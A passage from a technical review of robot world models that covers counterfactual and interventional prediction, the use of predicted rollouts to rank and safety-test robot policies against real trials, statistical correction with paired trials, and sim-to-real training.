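| Braked ahead | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| All 186 cases | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.67 |

Direct predictions from both models looked more like a drive in which nothing had happened. In one side-street example, the videos were fluent but omitted the vehicle that had pulled out. A second image network, CLIP, gave similar overall scores.

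The improved predictions used the recording of what happened next. Software estimated how far each recorded pixel was from the camera, built a 3D cloud of coloured points, and worked out how those points would have looked from the car's new position. The world model then filled in whatever the original camera had not captured. This required no retraining but roughly doubled the computing time, to about a minute and a half per case.

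Geometry accounted for most of the result. Moving the recorded pixels and keeping the direct prediction in the gaps already scored 0.68 with Vista and 0.67 with DrivingWorld. The final stages mainly made the picture cleaner. The experiment therefore shows that a counterfactual needs the later recording, but it doesn't show that these world models can do the abduction themselves.

It also doesn't show that the models forecast badly. A model that receives only the first 1.5 seconds has no information about a hidden vehicle that is about to pull out, so a drive without that vehicle may be a reasonable forecast. It is a mistake, though, to treat that forecast as an account of what would have happened on the recorded drive.

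The score can be high even when the video shows the wrong vehicle in the right kind of event, which is a weakness for investigations. When the team used pixels from a different case with a similar event, the predictions still scored 0.62 and 0.64, close to the 0.66 and 0.67 they got with the right case in the same test. A separate measure, which compares images region by region, detected the substitution.

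The largest limitation is that the other vehicles followed scripts and could not react. Zhang and colleagues justify this for a window of about a second, because drivers take roughly that long to respond. The justification fails over longer periods. A pedestrian who would have stopped if the car had slowed would keep walking in the prediction, because the recording shows her walking. Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash, which unfolded over 5.6 seconds, also assumed that Elaine Herzberg would not react to changes in the car's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues also collected ten pedestrian crossings but left them out of the results because there were too few to analyse separately.

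The method has a more basic limitation for a kitchen robot. In these drives, a new action changed the camera's position but did not affect the other vehicles. A firmer grip changes what happens to the glass itself, and rearranging recorded pixels cannot show whether that grip would have held.

### Using the same luck twice

Counterfactuals may also make reinforcement learning more efficient. The reward for an action depends partly on luck. A robot that carries a tray too fast may cross the room safely only because nobody stepped in its way, and the reward strengthens a bad habit. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) try to remove the effect of luck by asking how other actions would have turned out in the same circumstances.

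Kim and colleagues build on a method that runs several rollouts from the same moment and judges each by how far its score exceeds the average of the others. In the original method, chance events differ between rollouts, so somebody may step in front of the robot in one and not in another. Kim and colleagues instead take one rollout that actually happened and have a model rewrite it with different actions, so anyone who stepped out in the original also steps out in the rewritten versions.

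Data can't establish which of the coin example's causal models is true, but Kim and colleagues prove that training doesn't require this. Any causal model that gives the right probabilities for every action also gives the right policy update on average, provided that its counterfactuals are computed exactly. Both coin models correctly imply that the two grips do equally well on average, but they differ in how noisy the comparison is. If *Y* = *U*, the two grips get the same result every time, so there is no noise. If *Y* = *U* xor *a*, they always get opposite results, which is noisier than comparing two separate glasses. A badly chosen causal model can therefore slow training down without making the average update wrong.

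The theory also gives a condition under which sharing the luck is sure to reduce noise. Let *σ*(luck) be the standard deviation of the part of the score that no action affects. Let *σ*(interaction) be the most that an action's own effect varies with luck, again as a standard deviation. For groups of *m* rollouts, the condition is

*σ*(luck) ≥ (1 + √(*m* + 4)) · *σ*(interaction)

The experiments used groups of four, and at that size luck has to vary at least 3.8 times as much as the action's effect does. That is plausible when the luck is in who happens to walk through the kitchen, but less so when it is in whether a glass is wet, because wetness matters by changing whether a firmer grip helps.

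In simple decision problems, Kim and colleagues trained the rewriting model on pairs of outcomes that shared random events. They then worked without such pairs in Chrome Dino, a browser game where a dinosaur stands, jumps or ducks to avoid cacti and birds. They trained an ordinary diffusion model, which turns random noise into the next image. To rewrite a recorded step, they ran the model backwards to find noise that would have produced the recorded image, then ran it forwards from that noise with a different action.

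Policies trained with these rewritten rollouts collided with 3.77 per cent of obstacles, compared with 7.89 per cent for policies trained with freshly imagined ones. Each figure averages 15 training runs. Results with fresh rollouts had a spread of about 14 percentage points, so a few bad runs probably account for much of the gap. Consistency is still an advantage, since a developer may be able to do only one training run.

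The game suits the method unusually well because the obstacles don't depend on what the dinosaur does. In a kitchen, a dropped glass changes what everybody does next, so the recording is less useful for predicting what would have happened otherwise. The method also needs training data that covers the situations in the new rollouts. The upper bound on its error grows with the square root of how much more common a situation is in those rollouts than in the training data.

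### Branching from a saved moment

Comparing actions is simpler in a simulator, which can save a moment and try each action from there. Lin and Kocsis (2026) did this in *CarlHOI* with teams of simulated humanoid robots that carry a table around walls and through gaps. An existing policy moves the robots' joints as they head for a target point. The new software leaves that policy unchanged and steers the team by moving the target every half-second. It chooses from nine commands: go straight for the goal, aim up to 45 degrees to either side of it, or aim at a nearer or farther point.

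To train the world model, Lin and Kocsis saved the simulator's full state at regular intervals and ran either five or all nine commands from each saved state for 1.5 seconds. An ordinary recording shows only what followed the command the team received, while these branches also show the results of other commands, including falls, dropped tables and collisions, without damaging any real robot.

| Task | Policy alone | Policy steered by the world model |
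|---|---|---|
| Going around a wall | 50.6% | 89.0% |
| Passing through a narrow gap | 44.6% | 55.4% |
| Course with two walls and a gap | 22.0% | 47.5% |

These success rates are averages over teams of two to ten robots, although the world model was trained only on teams of four. Two other world-model planners, trained with the same simulation budget, made the policy worse, and at the walls they cut its success rate to about 30 per cent. A learned model that compares actions poorly can therefore do harm if a planner relies on it.

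Part of CarlHOI's training taught the model to rank branches that began at the same saved moment. Without this part, the success rate for teams of four fell by 7.3 percentage points in the gaps and 3.1 on the course. None of the four ablations replaced the branches with an equal amount of ordinary simulation, so it remains uncertain how much branching itself helps. Steering also helped less with unfamiliar objects. At the walls, it added 38.4 points when the team carried the table but only 9.1 with a bed and 8.2 with a sofa.

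The finished model steers a team using interventional predictions, which are sufficient for that purpose, although Lin and Kocsis call them counterfactual. The branched training data do contain several outcomes from the same moment, but during steering the model receives only the recent history and a proposed command.

### Futures that look alike

Comparing actions is harder when their results look the same. For the first few seconds, a plastic bowl on a warm hob looks like one on a cold hob. A world model trained to predict images may represent both futures in nearly the same way, giving a planner no basis for choosing the safe one. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability*, call this counterfactual collapse. They address it with a training signal that pushes the representations of two imagined futures apart when the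 outcomes differ, even if the images match, and pulls them together when the outcomes agree.

The researchers tested the model on three simulated tasks. In one, a robot arm pushes an object that may be hidden from view. In another, a robot finds its way through a maze whose corridors look alike. The third is a kitchen routine in which early steps determine whether later ones, such as turning on the stove or filling the kettle, are possible. Compared with the strongest rival model, the success rate rose from 65.1 to 74.6 per cent in the pushing task and from 67.3 to 78.9 per cent in the maze. In the kitchen, the share of failures caused by choosing a plan that scored well in the model but badly in the simulator fell from 18.4 to 9.7 per cent.

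Training requires a label for how each action really turned out. Zhou and Zhang took these labels from the simulator's hidden state, for example the position of the covered object. The rival models did not get the same labels, so some of the improvement may come from the extra information. Zhou and Zhang acknowledge this and leave the comparison that would settle it for later work. In a real kitchen, a temperature sensor or a person would have to supply the label for the warm hob.

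The work may also give developers a test to run before trusting a world model. The test measures how well the distances between predicted futures separate actions with different outcomes. Across the five rival models, the score correlated with planning success at 0.94 for the hidden object and 0.95 for the maze. Five models are too few to establish how well the test would work elsewhere, and it needs the same outcome labels. Zhou and Zhang don't claim to recover the true causal structure, and their predictions are also interventional.

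### The case for causal world models

Gupta and colleagues argue that embodied AI needs world models that represent causes. They write that large models trained on text and images mainly learn associations, which may limit their understanding of the physical world. In one of their examples, a simulated robot handles a cup and a drawer. The model should predict that the cup will break if the robot skips opening the drawer, and the cup's colour should not affect the prediction.

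They describe causes with structural equations, in which each quantity is a function of its direct causes and some noise:

*X* = *f*(causes of *X*, *U*)

A complete and correct set of such equations can answer questions at all three levels. Gupta and colleagues want one such model to work across many robots and environments. They recognise that the usual methods of causal research do not achieve this, partly because a camera image is not already divided into well-defined variables such as "cup" and "wetness".

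The position paper offers arguments but no experiment. Its argument for interventional prediction is strong. A model that learned from the person steering the robot would predict that firm grips break 3 per cent of glasses, but a robot that relied on this prediction would break 15 per cent. Richens and Everitt's theorem that sufficiently adaptable agents must have learned a causal model also supports this argument.

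Developers may not need to design such a model around explicit causes. If a robot tries varied actions and records everything its policy uses, an ordinary world model trained on the results can learn what each action leads to. Gupta and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as intrinsically causal, because the learner has to take in the consequences of its actions. Explicit causal methods are more useful when the data come from human demonstrations or web video, which often don't record the reasons for an action.

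The proposed standard for a good world model also includes accurate counterfactuals. Predicting, before the robot acts, that a cup will break if the drawer stays shut is an interventional prediction, so the example of the cup and the drawer doesn't show why a robot would need counterfactuals in the strict sense.

### Which uses need the strict counterfactual

In the 2025 Oxford doctoral thesis *Causal Artificial Intelligence for Robust Robot Reasoning under Uncertainty*, Cannizzaro places robot planning and manipulation at the interventional level and explanations of a robot's past behaviour at the counterfactual level. If that division is right, the coin problem doesn't prevent prediction from breaking the training circle.

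Inventing training scenarios needs only interventional prediction. A policy learning to handle wet glasses benefits from any realistic example of a glass slipping, whether or not a particular glass would have slipped on a particular night. Estimating a policy's average risk also needs only interventional prediction, because the average depends on how often each outcome follows from the policy's actions. Two causal models that predict the same outcome probabilities for every intervention will give the same average. For both tasks, the obstacles are coverage and model accuracy.

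Recorded near misses can still make invented scenarios more useful. If a developer rewinds a recording to a moment before a child runs into the kitchen, most of the new futures she generates will probably contain no child, as the missing vehicles in the driving experiment suggest. She can instead start the prediction after the child has come into view, or add a child to the scene. Either way, she gets interventional predictions from a dangerous starting point without needing to know what the recorded child would have done.

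Yang and colleagues argue that choosing an action takes more than this, because the robot must compare its options. Their robot infers hidden properties such as mass and friction, then simulates all the candidate actions under the same guess. It switches plans only if the new plan does better on average and rarely does worse than the current one under a shared guess. This pairing can also save computation. If the two plans' scores have equal variance and a correlation of *ρ*, pairing multiplies the number of rollouts needed by 1 − *ρ*, so a correlation of 0.9 cuts it to a tenth.

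*WhatIf* sets out this design with proofs and a plan for experiments in simulators, but it reports no results. Its rule about individual harm is also open to question. Most owners would want a new grip that breaks half as many glasses as the old one, even if it breaks a few that the old one would have spared. The rule is more appealing when a change protects some people at the expense of others, such as when a new way of moving is safer around adults but more dangerous around children. But developers can discover that by predicting the risk for adults and children separately, and those predictions are interventional.

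Explaining an incident does require the strict counterfactual. If a robot burns a child, the family may ask whether she would have been unhurt if it had stopped when she called out. An investigator can't answer that with an average over similar kitchens. The investigator needs to know how this child was moving, how hot this pan was and how long this robot took to stop, and has to infer from the log whatever the sensors didn't measure directly.

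Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash show how a counterfactual answer might look when the log leaves some of the circumstances uncertain. The simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 scenarios, but this doesn't mean she would have had an 85 per cent chance of escaping, because the scenarios may not have been equally likely. An engineer deciding whether to switch the Volvo's emergency braking back on would only need to know how often it prevents collisions of that kind, which is an interventional question.

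### Where the paired outcomes come from

Strict counterfactuals are hard to test because a real episode has only one outcome. Zhang and colleagues had to replay episodes in the CARLA simulator to get the correct answers, and Yang and colleagues plan to copy simulator states for the same purpose. CarlHOI's branches also come from a simulator, though they are used for interventional prediction.

Such a simulator guarantees that two runs start from the same circumstances, but not that either run is realistic. If its wet glasses are as easy to grip as its dry ones, it will produce matched pairs in which grips of 5 and 7 newtons both hold every time. A model trained on those pairs would predict that a firmer grip could not have helped last night. Correcting the simulator requires measuring how real wet glasses slip, so the simulator now needs trusted outcomes instead of the world model.

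Running a diffusion model backwards, as Kim and colleagues did with the dinosaur game, avoids the need for paired examples, but the answer depends on how that particular model relates noise to images. They proved that such counterfactuals can be exact, but only relative to a causal model that fits the data, which may not be the true one. This is good enough to improve a policy on average, but it can't establish the cause of a single event, such as a glass falling.

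Engineers can approximate matched pairs with real objects. They might take glasses from the same box, wet them with the same amount of soapy water, and have a robot in an empty room grip half of them with 5 newtons and half with 7. The more closely the glasses match, the less hidden differences can affect the comparison. Children can't be matched this closely, and running such an experiment on them would be unethical.

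Interventional predictions are easier to check. A robot can repeat a harmless action many times, and engineers can compare the frequency of each result with the model's prediction.

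## Predicted outcomes compared with real robot outcomes

To replace real trials in testing, a predictor has to get whole rollouts right, not only the result of one repeated action. Several research groups have therefore run the same policies in a predictor and on real robots and compared the scores.

One reason to predict outcomes instead of running real trials is to save time. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of one generalist policy in which 2,500 rollouts took 100 hours of human work. Developers have to repeat such tests for every new version.

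An early comparison, from 2024, used SIMPLER, a set of scenes that Xuanlin Li, Kyle Hsu and colleagues built in a physics simulator to copy real test set-ups. The policies being tested had been trained only on recordings of real robots, so the scenes had to look and respond enough like the real set-ups for the policies to behave normally. The team tuned the simulated arm until it moved nearly the same way as the real arm when given the same commands, and put photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects. Policies that did better in these scenes also tended to do better on the real robots.

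SIMPLER measured ranking errors with the mean maximum rank violation, a score that later studies adopted. For each policy, the score takes the largest difference in real success rate between that policy and any other that the predictor ranks on the wrong side of it. It then averages these differences over all the policies. Suppose three policies really succeed in 80, 60 and 50 per cent of trials, and the predictor swaps the last two. The swap counts as 0.1 for each of those two and 0 for the best policy, so the score is 0.2/3, or about 0.07. A perfect ranking scores 0. Swapping a good policy with a bad one raises the score much more than swapping two nearly equal ones.

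Copying a scene this way takes a lot of work. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) write in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* that making a simulator look realistic enough can take experts months, and that people and soft objects are especially hard to simulate accurately. A world model that has learned from video can start from a photograph instead.

### How a world model replaces the robot

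Tests with a world model follow the same loop in all the recent studies:

1. The test starts with a real or edited image of a scene, usually from several cameras, and an instruction such as "put the banana into the basket".
2. The policy receives the images and the instruction and outputs a short stretch of movement.
3. The world model receives the images and the planned movement, and generates the video frames that would follow.
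4. The policy receives the generated frames as if they came from its cameras, and outputs the next movement.
5. The policy and the world model continue to take turns until time runs out. A person or a vision-language model then watches the video and scores it.

Errors that build up over a predicted rollout can also cause the policy to choose the wrong actions. If the world model predicts a glass two centimetres too far to the left, the policy reaches too far left, and the next predicted frames may show a firm grip on a glass that a real robot would have missed.

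The details of the loop affect what it can detect. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the instruction to the policy but not to the world model, so the world model cannot simply draw the result that the instruction describes. The software tracks the arm's position by adding up the policy's commands. This assumes that the arm goes where the policy sends it, which is wrong if the arm is pressing against a shelf.

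### Agreement about which policy is better

Choromanski and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, compared eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on a two-armed robot. Their world model was Veo 2, a video generator they trained further on robot recordings. The five tasks included putting grapes in one compartment of a box and a snack bar in the pocket of a lunch bag. The team used 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and some instructions had spelling mistakes or were in another language. People marked each eight-second generated rollout as a success or a failure. The whole study included more than 1,600 real trials.

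The predicted success rates ranked the policies in nearly the right order and correlated with the real success rates, but were lower than them.

The team then tested five of the policies in less familiar scenes. They used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small soft toy, a large soft toy or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle to the starting photographs, and built the same scenes on real tables. For the best policy, the world model correctly predicted that the toys would reduce performance least, the cloth more and the unfamiliar objects most. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the real success rates, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship. All five policies usually failed with unfamiliar objects, which made them harder to rank.

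The generated videos also showed why many of those failures happened. When instructed to put a pink brush in a bowl, the best policy reached for a banana, an object from its training data. A developer could use this information to decide which demonstrations to record next.

A university laboratory can build a similar tool for a narrow set of tasks. Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, recorded about 600 short episodes for each task, which took one person about six hours. Their world models run on one consumer graphics card and can generate stable video for more than ten minutes. The team tested four types of policy, at several stages of training, on four tasks: pushing a T-shaped block, threading a rope through clips, placing a mug on a plate and sweeping a pile of pieces into a tray. Each policy started from the same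 20 arrangements of objects in the world model and on the real robot.

In all four tasks, policies that scored higher in the world model also tended to score higher on the robot. But the 20 arrangements came from the same range of situations as the world model's training data, and the team restricted some movements. In the block task, for instance, the arms could move only in a flat plane. The results therefore provide little evidence about unfamiliar situations.

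*RoboWorld* covers more varied places. Jeon and colleagues trained their world model on DROID, a large public collection of robot recordings. They compared its results with RoboArena, a benchmark that ranks policies by their performance on real robots with the same set-up. They tested eight public policies, starting each generated rollout from the first images of a real RoboArena trial. The 4,186 rollouts, each 30 seconds long, took about 100 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

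A vision-language model, GPT-4o, scored each rollout from 0 to 5. The average scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 with the real leaderboard and a Spearman correlation, which compares only rank order, of 0.970. Swapping two neighbours in a list of eight would lower the Spearman correlation from 1 to 0.976, so the two rankings were almost the same.

The correlation depends on the scoring method and on which model does the scoring:

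| Model that scored the videos | Correlation using the 0 to 5 score | Correlation using success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.989 | 0.901 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.944 | 0.876 |

The 0 to 5 score gives a policy partial credit when the world model makes an unrealistic prediction. If the robot reaches the right cup and the cup dissolves in its grip, the rollout gets a 3, because the policy may have done nothing wrong. This scoring is sensible for comparing policies, but the average score does not estimate how often the robot would finish the task. The success rate does estimate this, but it correlated less well with real outcomes.

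Eight policies are also a small sample. The standard 95 per cent confidence interval is about 0.94 to 0.998 for the correlation of 0.989, and about 0.54 to 0.98 for the correlation of 0.901. These intervals rest on the generous assumption that the eight policies are a random sample of the policies developers might want to test.

### Predicted accidents repeated on a real robot

Choromanski and colleagues also used their world model to look for dangers. They generated pairs of an image and a request, and a language model kept only those in which the scene contained a hazard, the safe choice depended on both the image and the words, and something was ambiguous. For example, a request to pick up "the bottle" might come with a picture of several bottles, one of them unsafe to handle. They left out requests such as pouring bleach on an electronic device, because a filter can reject those without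 knowing how the policy moves.

The team then ran its strongest policy in these scenes inside the world model and published examples of failures. In one, the robot was told "Quick, grab the red block!" and touched a person's hand as it reached for the block. In another, it was told to close a laptop and shut the lid without first removing a pair of scissors, which could have broken the screen. The team recreated both scenes with real props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

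This is good evidence that a predictor can identify a danger before anyone has encountered it. The prediction also made the real test safer because the team knew where to use a prop instead of a person. An ordinary success rate might not have revealed either problem.

Two confirmed examples don't show how reliable the method is. Choromanski and colleagues don't report how many accidents the world model predicted in total, or what share of them a real robot would repeat. They also don't report how often the real policy was dangerous in scenes where the prediction looked safe. Missed dangers matter more for safety than false alarms because they can lead to dangerous behavior in someone's home, whereas a false alarm wastes some of an engineer's time. Finding missed dangers requires real trials in a sample of the scenes that looked safe.

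Video also doesn't record force, so a light touch on the hand and a hard blow can look much the same for the first few frames. The team reports that its world model still makes mistakes about contact between objects.

### What a high correlation shows

A predictor can correlate perfectly with reality and still be wrong about every policy, as in this invented example:

| Policy | Real success rate | Predicted success rate |
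|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The correlation is exactly 1, because adding 0.2 to every value leaves the points on a straight line. But a company relying on these predictions that required a success rate of 0.85 before selling a robot would approve policy C, which fails in three trials out of ten. The predictor lacks calibration, meaning agreement between the predicted rates and the real ones. A good ranking is enough for a developer deciding which policy to keep improving, but anyone deciding whether to let a robot into a kitchen needs to know how often it fails.

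When Jeon and colleagues compared GPT-4o's scores with people's on about 100 rollouts, GPT-4o's were about one point higher on average. It sometimes marked the task as finished in videos where almost nothing had moved. The correlation stays high as long as GPT-4o inflates scores by about the same amount for every policy.

Correlation also depends on how different the policies are. Suppose a predictor's errors have a standard deviation of 0.05. If the real success rates of the policies have a standard deviation of 0.2, the expected correlation is

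0.2 / √(0.2² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.97

If the policies are more alike, with a standard deviation of 0.03, the same predictor's correlation is only about 0.51. A study that includes some very weak policies can therefore report an excellent correlation even if the same world model is little help to a developer choosing between two similar versions of a policy.

A ranking may also fail for new kinds of policy. All eight policies in the Gemini study were versions of one model, so they probably moved in similar ways. A policy that moves faster or grips harder may take the world model beyond its training data, where the world model's errors could be larger and favour that policy. The risk is greater when developers use the world model to choose the option with the best predicted result, as in the example of the 100 ways of carrying a tray.

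A comparison can include the right policies but still use real results from the wrong places. Jeon and colleagues edited real starting images to show eight extreme environments, including a mine tunnel, an operating room and the inside of a spacecraft. Scores in these scenes correlated at 0.970 with the RoboArena leaderboard, and the team suggests using the method to check policies before sending robots to such places. But the leaderboard comes from RoboArena's own test sites, and nobody ran the policies in a mine or a spacecraft. A world model whose predictions didn't take the new surroundings into account would also reproduce the usual ranking. The result shows that the ranking holds when the scenery changes in generated video, but leaves open whether it would hold for real robots in those environments.

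Rare harm barely changes these figures. If a policy scalds someone once in 1,000 rollouts, a world model that never generates a scald can still rank the policy correctly. *RoboWorld* ran each policy about 520 times, so at that rate even a perfect world model would have had only about a 41 per cent chance of generating at least one scald for a given policy.

### What makes a world model reliable for testing

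Ma and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the company GigaAI studied why some world models match real outcomes better than others. They built a benchmark from 2,989 recordings of eight tasks. People steered the robot in about half of the recordings, and policies with mixed success controlled it in the other half. The researchers also took 324,000 short generated segments from entries to a public competition with more than 100 teams. These segments formed roughly 11,000 to 16,000 complete rollouts of 20 to 30 segments each. Three people scored each rollout from 0 to 3, based on whether it ended the same way as the real trial and whether the movements looked physically right.

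The researchers then checked which automatic measures of video quality agreed with these scores. Consistency in objects' appearance from frame to frame correlated with the scores at 0.88. Background steadiness correlated at −0.45, because a video in which nothing moves has a perfectly steady background but is useless for testing, since it looks the same whatever the robot does.

Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, distinguish between a video whose frames fit together smoothly and one that shows a consistent world. A video of a glass gradually melting into the gripper can be smooth from frame to frame, but it doesn't show whether a real glass would have slipped.

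A vision-language model was poor at rating contact, friction and other physical details. Its ratings had a correlation of −0.11 with the human scores. A smaller model that Ma and colleagues trained on the human scores did much better at the overall rating. It gave the same score as people on 88 per cent of more than 5,000 videos and was off by two levels on fewer than 1 per cent. Software may therefore be able to do most of the scoring, but people still need to check cases that depend on subtle contact.

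World models' predictions also get worse as the video gets longer. Ma and colleagues generated 40 seconds of video with several models and used a standard distance to measure how far the images drifted from real ones. For one common model, the distance rose from 220 in the first eight seconds to 317 in the last eight. Adding a memory that always keeps the first frame and a summary of later ones reduced these figures to 41 and 122, but the distance still nearly tripled within 40 seconds. The Gemini study tested only eight seconds at a time, far less than it takes to tidy a kitchen.

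How a model receives the robot's actions also affects how closely the generated arm follows the correct path. When the actions entered through the model's attention layers, the arm scored 0.162 on this measure, where higher is better, barely above the 0.158 it scored when the model received no actions. Drawing the planned gripper positions and camera movements as images aligned with the video raised the score to 0.353. A world model that follows actions poorly can't be used to distinguish a careful policy from a careless one, even if its video looks realistic.

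Ma and colleagues used these findings to build their own world model, GigaWorld-1, which they report beats a strong general-purpose model by 14.9 per cent. That figure averages six measures of video quality, including how attractive the images look, so it doesn't measure agreement with real robots. One of the six, which compares written descriptions of the real and generated videos, had a correlation of only 0.11 with the human scores. A more relevant test compared predicted and real success rates on four tasks: putting a banana in a basket, putting a bowl on a plate, folding paper boxes and pouring fries into a box. GigaWorld-1's predictions were closer to the real rates than those of three competition models.

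### Whether world models predict too much success

In the four-task test, the competition models often predicted that policies would succeed when the real robot failed. Overestimating success is worse for safety than underestimating it. Ma and colleagues explain that generated videos can look plausible without showing the consequences of a poor action, and they identify failures that depend on contact as a remaining problem. Wang and colleagues also found slightly inflated scores in three of their four tasks.

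Training data could explain these errors. In expert demonstrations, an object nearly always rises when the gripper closes and lifts, so a world model trained on little else may predict that the object will rise even when the fingers have closed beside it. If so, Sinha and colleagues' complaint that most groups release only successful demonstrations would apply to world models as well as to policies.

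The evidence for this explanation is indirect. The competition's training data included failures, and Wang and colleagues recorded free play instead of polished demonstrations, yet in both cases the world models predicted too much success. Choromanski and colleagues found that their world model predicted too little. One likely reason is that it sometimes made objects appear from nowhere during a grasp, which could spoil a rollout that would have succeeded in reality. Ma and colleagues varied where the training data came from, but not how many failures it contained. A clearer test would train the same world model with and without failures and compare its predictions with real trials. The failures could be harmless ones, such as dropped blocks.

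The two kinds of error can also cancel out in the total number of successes. Suppose a policy succeeds in 70 of 100 real trials. If the world model predicts failure for 15 of the successes and success for 15 of the failures, it will still predict 70 successes, although it is wrong about 30 trials. Engineers can discover this only by comparing predicted and real outcomes scene by scene.

### Correcting predictions with paired trials

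If engineers know how far a predictor is off, they can correct for it. Apurva Badithela, David Snyder and colleagues developed this idea for robots in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. They run a policy in many simulated scenes and repeat a few of them on a real robot. They estimate the simulator's average error from the paired scenes and use it to correct the result from the larger set. Statisticians call the general approach prediction-powered inference.

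Suppose a policy succeeds in 80 per cent of 1,000 simulated scenes. Engineers also run it in 50 randomly chosen scenes both ways, and it succeeds in 78 per cent of them in simulation but only 62 per cent in reality. The corrected estimate is

0.80 + (0.62 − 0.78) = 0.64

The real trials alone would have given 0.62. The policy also did worse than usual in the simulated versions of the 50 scenes, so those scenes seem to have been a little harder than average. The corrected figure is slightly higher to account for this.

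If the 50 scenes are a fair sample, this estimate is right on average however bad the simulator is. A simulator that adds 0.2 to every success rate adds it to both simulated figures, and the two errors cancel. But its precision depends on how well simulation and reality agree in individual scenes. The same success rates of 78 and 62 per cent could come from very different results:

| Result in the 50 paired scenes | Close agreement | Agreement only by chance |
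|---|---|---|
| Success in both | 31 | 24 |
| Success only in simulation | 8 | 15 |
| Success only in reality | 0 | 7 |
| Failure in both | 11 | 4 |
| Approximate 95% interval for the corrected rate | 0.54 to 0.74 | 0.46 to 0.82 |

Without the simulator, the interval from the 50 real trials would be about 0.49 to 0.75. The simulator therefore helps if it agrees closely with reality, and otherwise makes the estimate less precise. Engineers can avoid this by giving the simulated results less weight when the agreement is poor. With the best weight and very many simulated runs, the number of real trials needed for a given precision is multiplied by about

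1 − *ρ*²

where *ρ* is the correlation between simulated and real success across scenes for a single policy. In the column with close agreement, *ρ* is about 0.68, which would save up to 46 per cent of the real trials. If *ρ* is 0, simulation saves nothing.

Badithela and colleagues tested their method on two policies with a physics simulator and reported needing about 20 to 25 per cent fewer real trials. By the formula, a correlation of roughly 0.45 to 0.5 between simulated and real outcomes in individual scenes would allow a reduction of that size. *RoboWorld*'s correlation of 0.989 is between averages over hundreds of rollouts, which hide most of the errors in individual scenes. A world model can therefore rank eight policies very well and still often be wrong about whether a particular policy will drop a particular glass.

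The correction also requires real trials, because engineers can't learn the predictor's average error from the predictor alone. They need new pairs of predicted and real outcomes when they change the policy substantially or move the robot to new surroundings, because either change may alter that error.

The number of real trials limits how well the method can rule out rare harm. If nobody is hurt in the 50 paired trials, either in simulation or in reality, then by the rule of three the real policy could still hurt someone in up to about 6 per cent of scenes. Running a million more simulated scenes would not lower that figure, because the simulator may never produce the kind of harm that occurs in reality.

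Engineers could use their real trials more efficiently by splitting them between scenes predicted to be dangerous and a random sample of those predicted to be safe. If 300 scenes in that sample produced no harm on the real robot, the rule of three would put the rate of missed danger in the predicted-safe group below about 1 per cent. The engineers would have to use mannequins in place of the people in some of these scenes. The result would apply to children only if the robot and the world model made no more mistakes around a moving child than around a mannequin.

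## Robots trained in simulated or predicted worlds

Training a policy in a predictor requires a more accurate predictor than testing a fixed policy does, because each update adjusts the policy to score well in the predictor, even when that means exploiting the predictor's errors. Researchers therefore have to test the trained policy on a real robot, or at least in a separate simulator, and count how many real trials were still needed.

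### Physics simulators and domain randomisation

Engineers rarely know the exact friction between a gripper and a glass, so a policy trained on a single guess may fail on the real object. Domain randomisation replaces the guess with a range. Before each simulated rollout, the software draws new values for quantities such as friction, mass, motor strength, lighting and colour. The policy *π* is then trained to maximise

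E[*J*(*π*, *ξ*)], with settings *ξ* drawn from *P*(*ξ*)

where *J*(*π*, *ξ*) is its expected score under the settings *ξ*. If the range is wide enough, the real world is just one more variation.

Suppose a gripper holds a 300-gram glass between two fingers. The glass weighs about 3 newtons, so each finger must press with at least 3/(2*μ*) newtons, where *μ* is the coefficient of friction. That is 2.5 newtons at *μ* = 0.6 and 5 newtons at *μ* = 0.3. A policy trained only at 0.6 may learn to press with 2.6 newtons, and it will then drop a wet glass with a *μ* of 0.3. A policy trained on values from 0.3 to 0.9 can learn to press with 5 newtons every time, or to start gently and tighten its grip when the glass begins to slip. Always pressing with 5 newtons is simpler to learn, but it breaks any glass that cracks at 4 newtons.

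In 2017, Josh Tobin and colleagues trained an object detector entirely on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures, and it located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. A year later, OpenAI used simulation to train a robot hand to turn a block to requested positions. The real hand managed a median of 13 turns in a row before failing when the simulation's physics had been randomised, compared with zero without randomisation.

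Walking suited simulation particularly well. A legged robot deals mainly with its own body, which its makers can measure, and with the ground, which it touches only at the feet. It can often correct a bad step with the next one. Where the equations were poor, engineers could supplement them with a little data that was safe to collect. In 2019, Jemin Hwangbo and colleagues modelled the motors of ANYmal, a four-legged robot, with a neural network trained on less than four minutes of recordings. In 2020, Joonho Lee and colleagues trained a controller for the same kind of robot on rigid simulated ground, where nearly all of its early falls took place. With that controller, the robot crossed real mud and snow.

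Handling objects is harder because every new object has its own shape, weight and surface. Dong, Bagchi and colleagues point out in *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach* (2026) that contact, friction and deformation are hard to simulate accurately, even when engineers fit the contact settings to real measurements. In 2019, OpenAI's robot hand manipulated a Rubik's cube after roughly 13,000 years of simulated practice across all the experiments. It succeeded in about 60 per cent of attempts, and in 20 per cent when the cube was scrambled as thoroughly as possible.

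By 2025, simulation was useful for training robots to manipulate objects, though mostly as a supplement to real data. Abhiram Maddukuri and colleagues found that adding simulated data to real demonstrations improved performance on real tasks by an average of 38 per cent, even when the simulated scenes differed noticeably from the real ones. SimpleVLA-RL, by Haozhan Li and colleagues, trained a generalist policy on four two-armed tasks using only simulated data for those tasks. Reinforcement learning in the simulator raised the policy's average success rate on the real robot from 17.5 to 38.5 per cent, a large gain, though the robot still failed more often than it succeeded.

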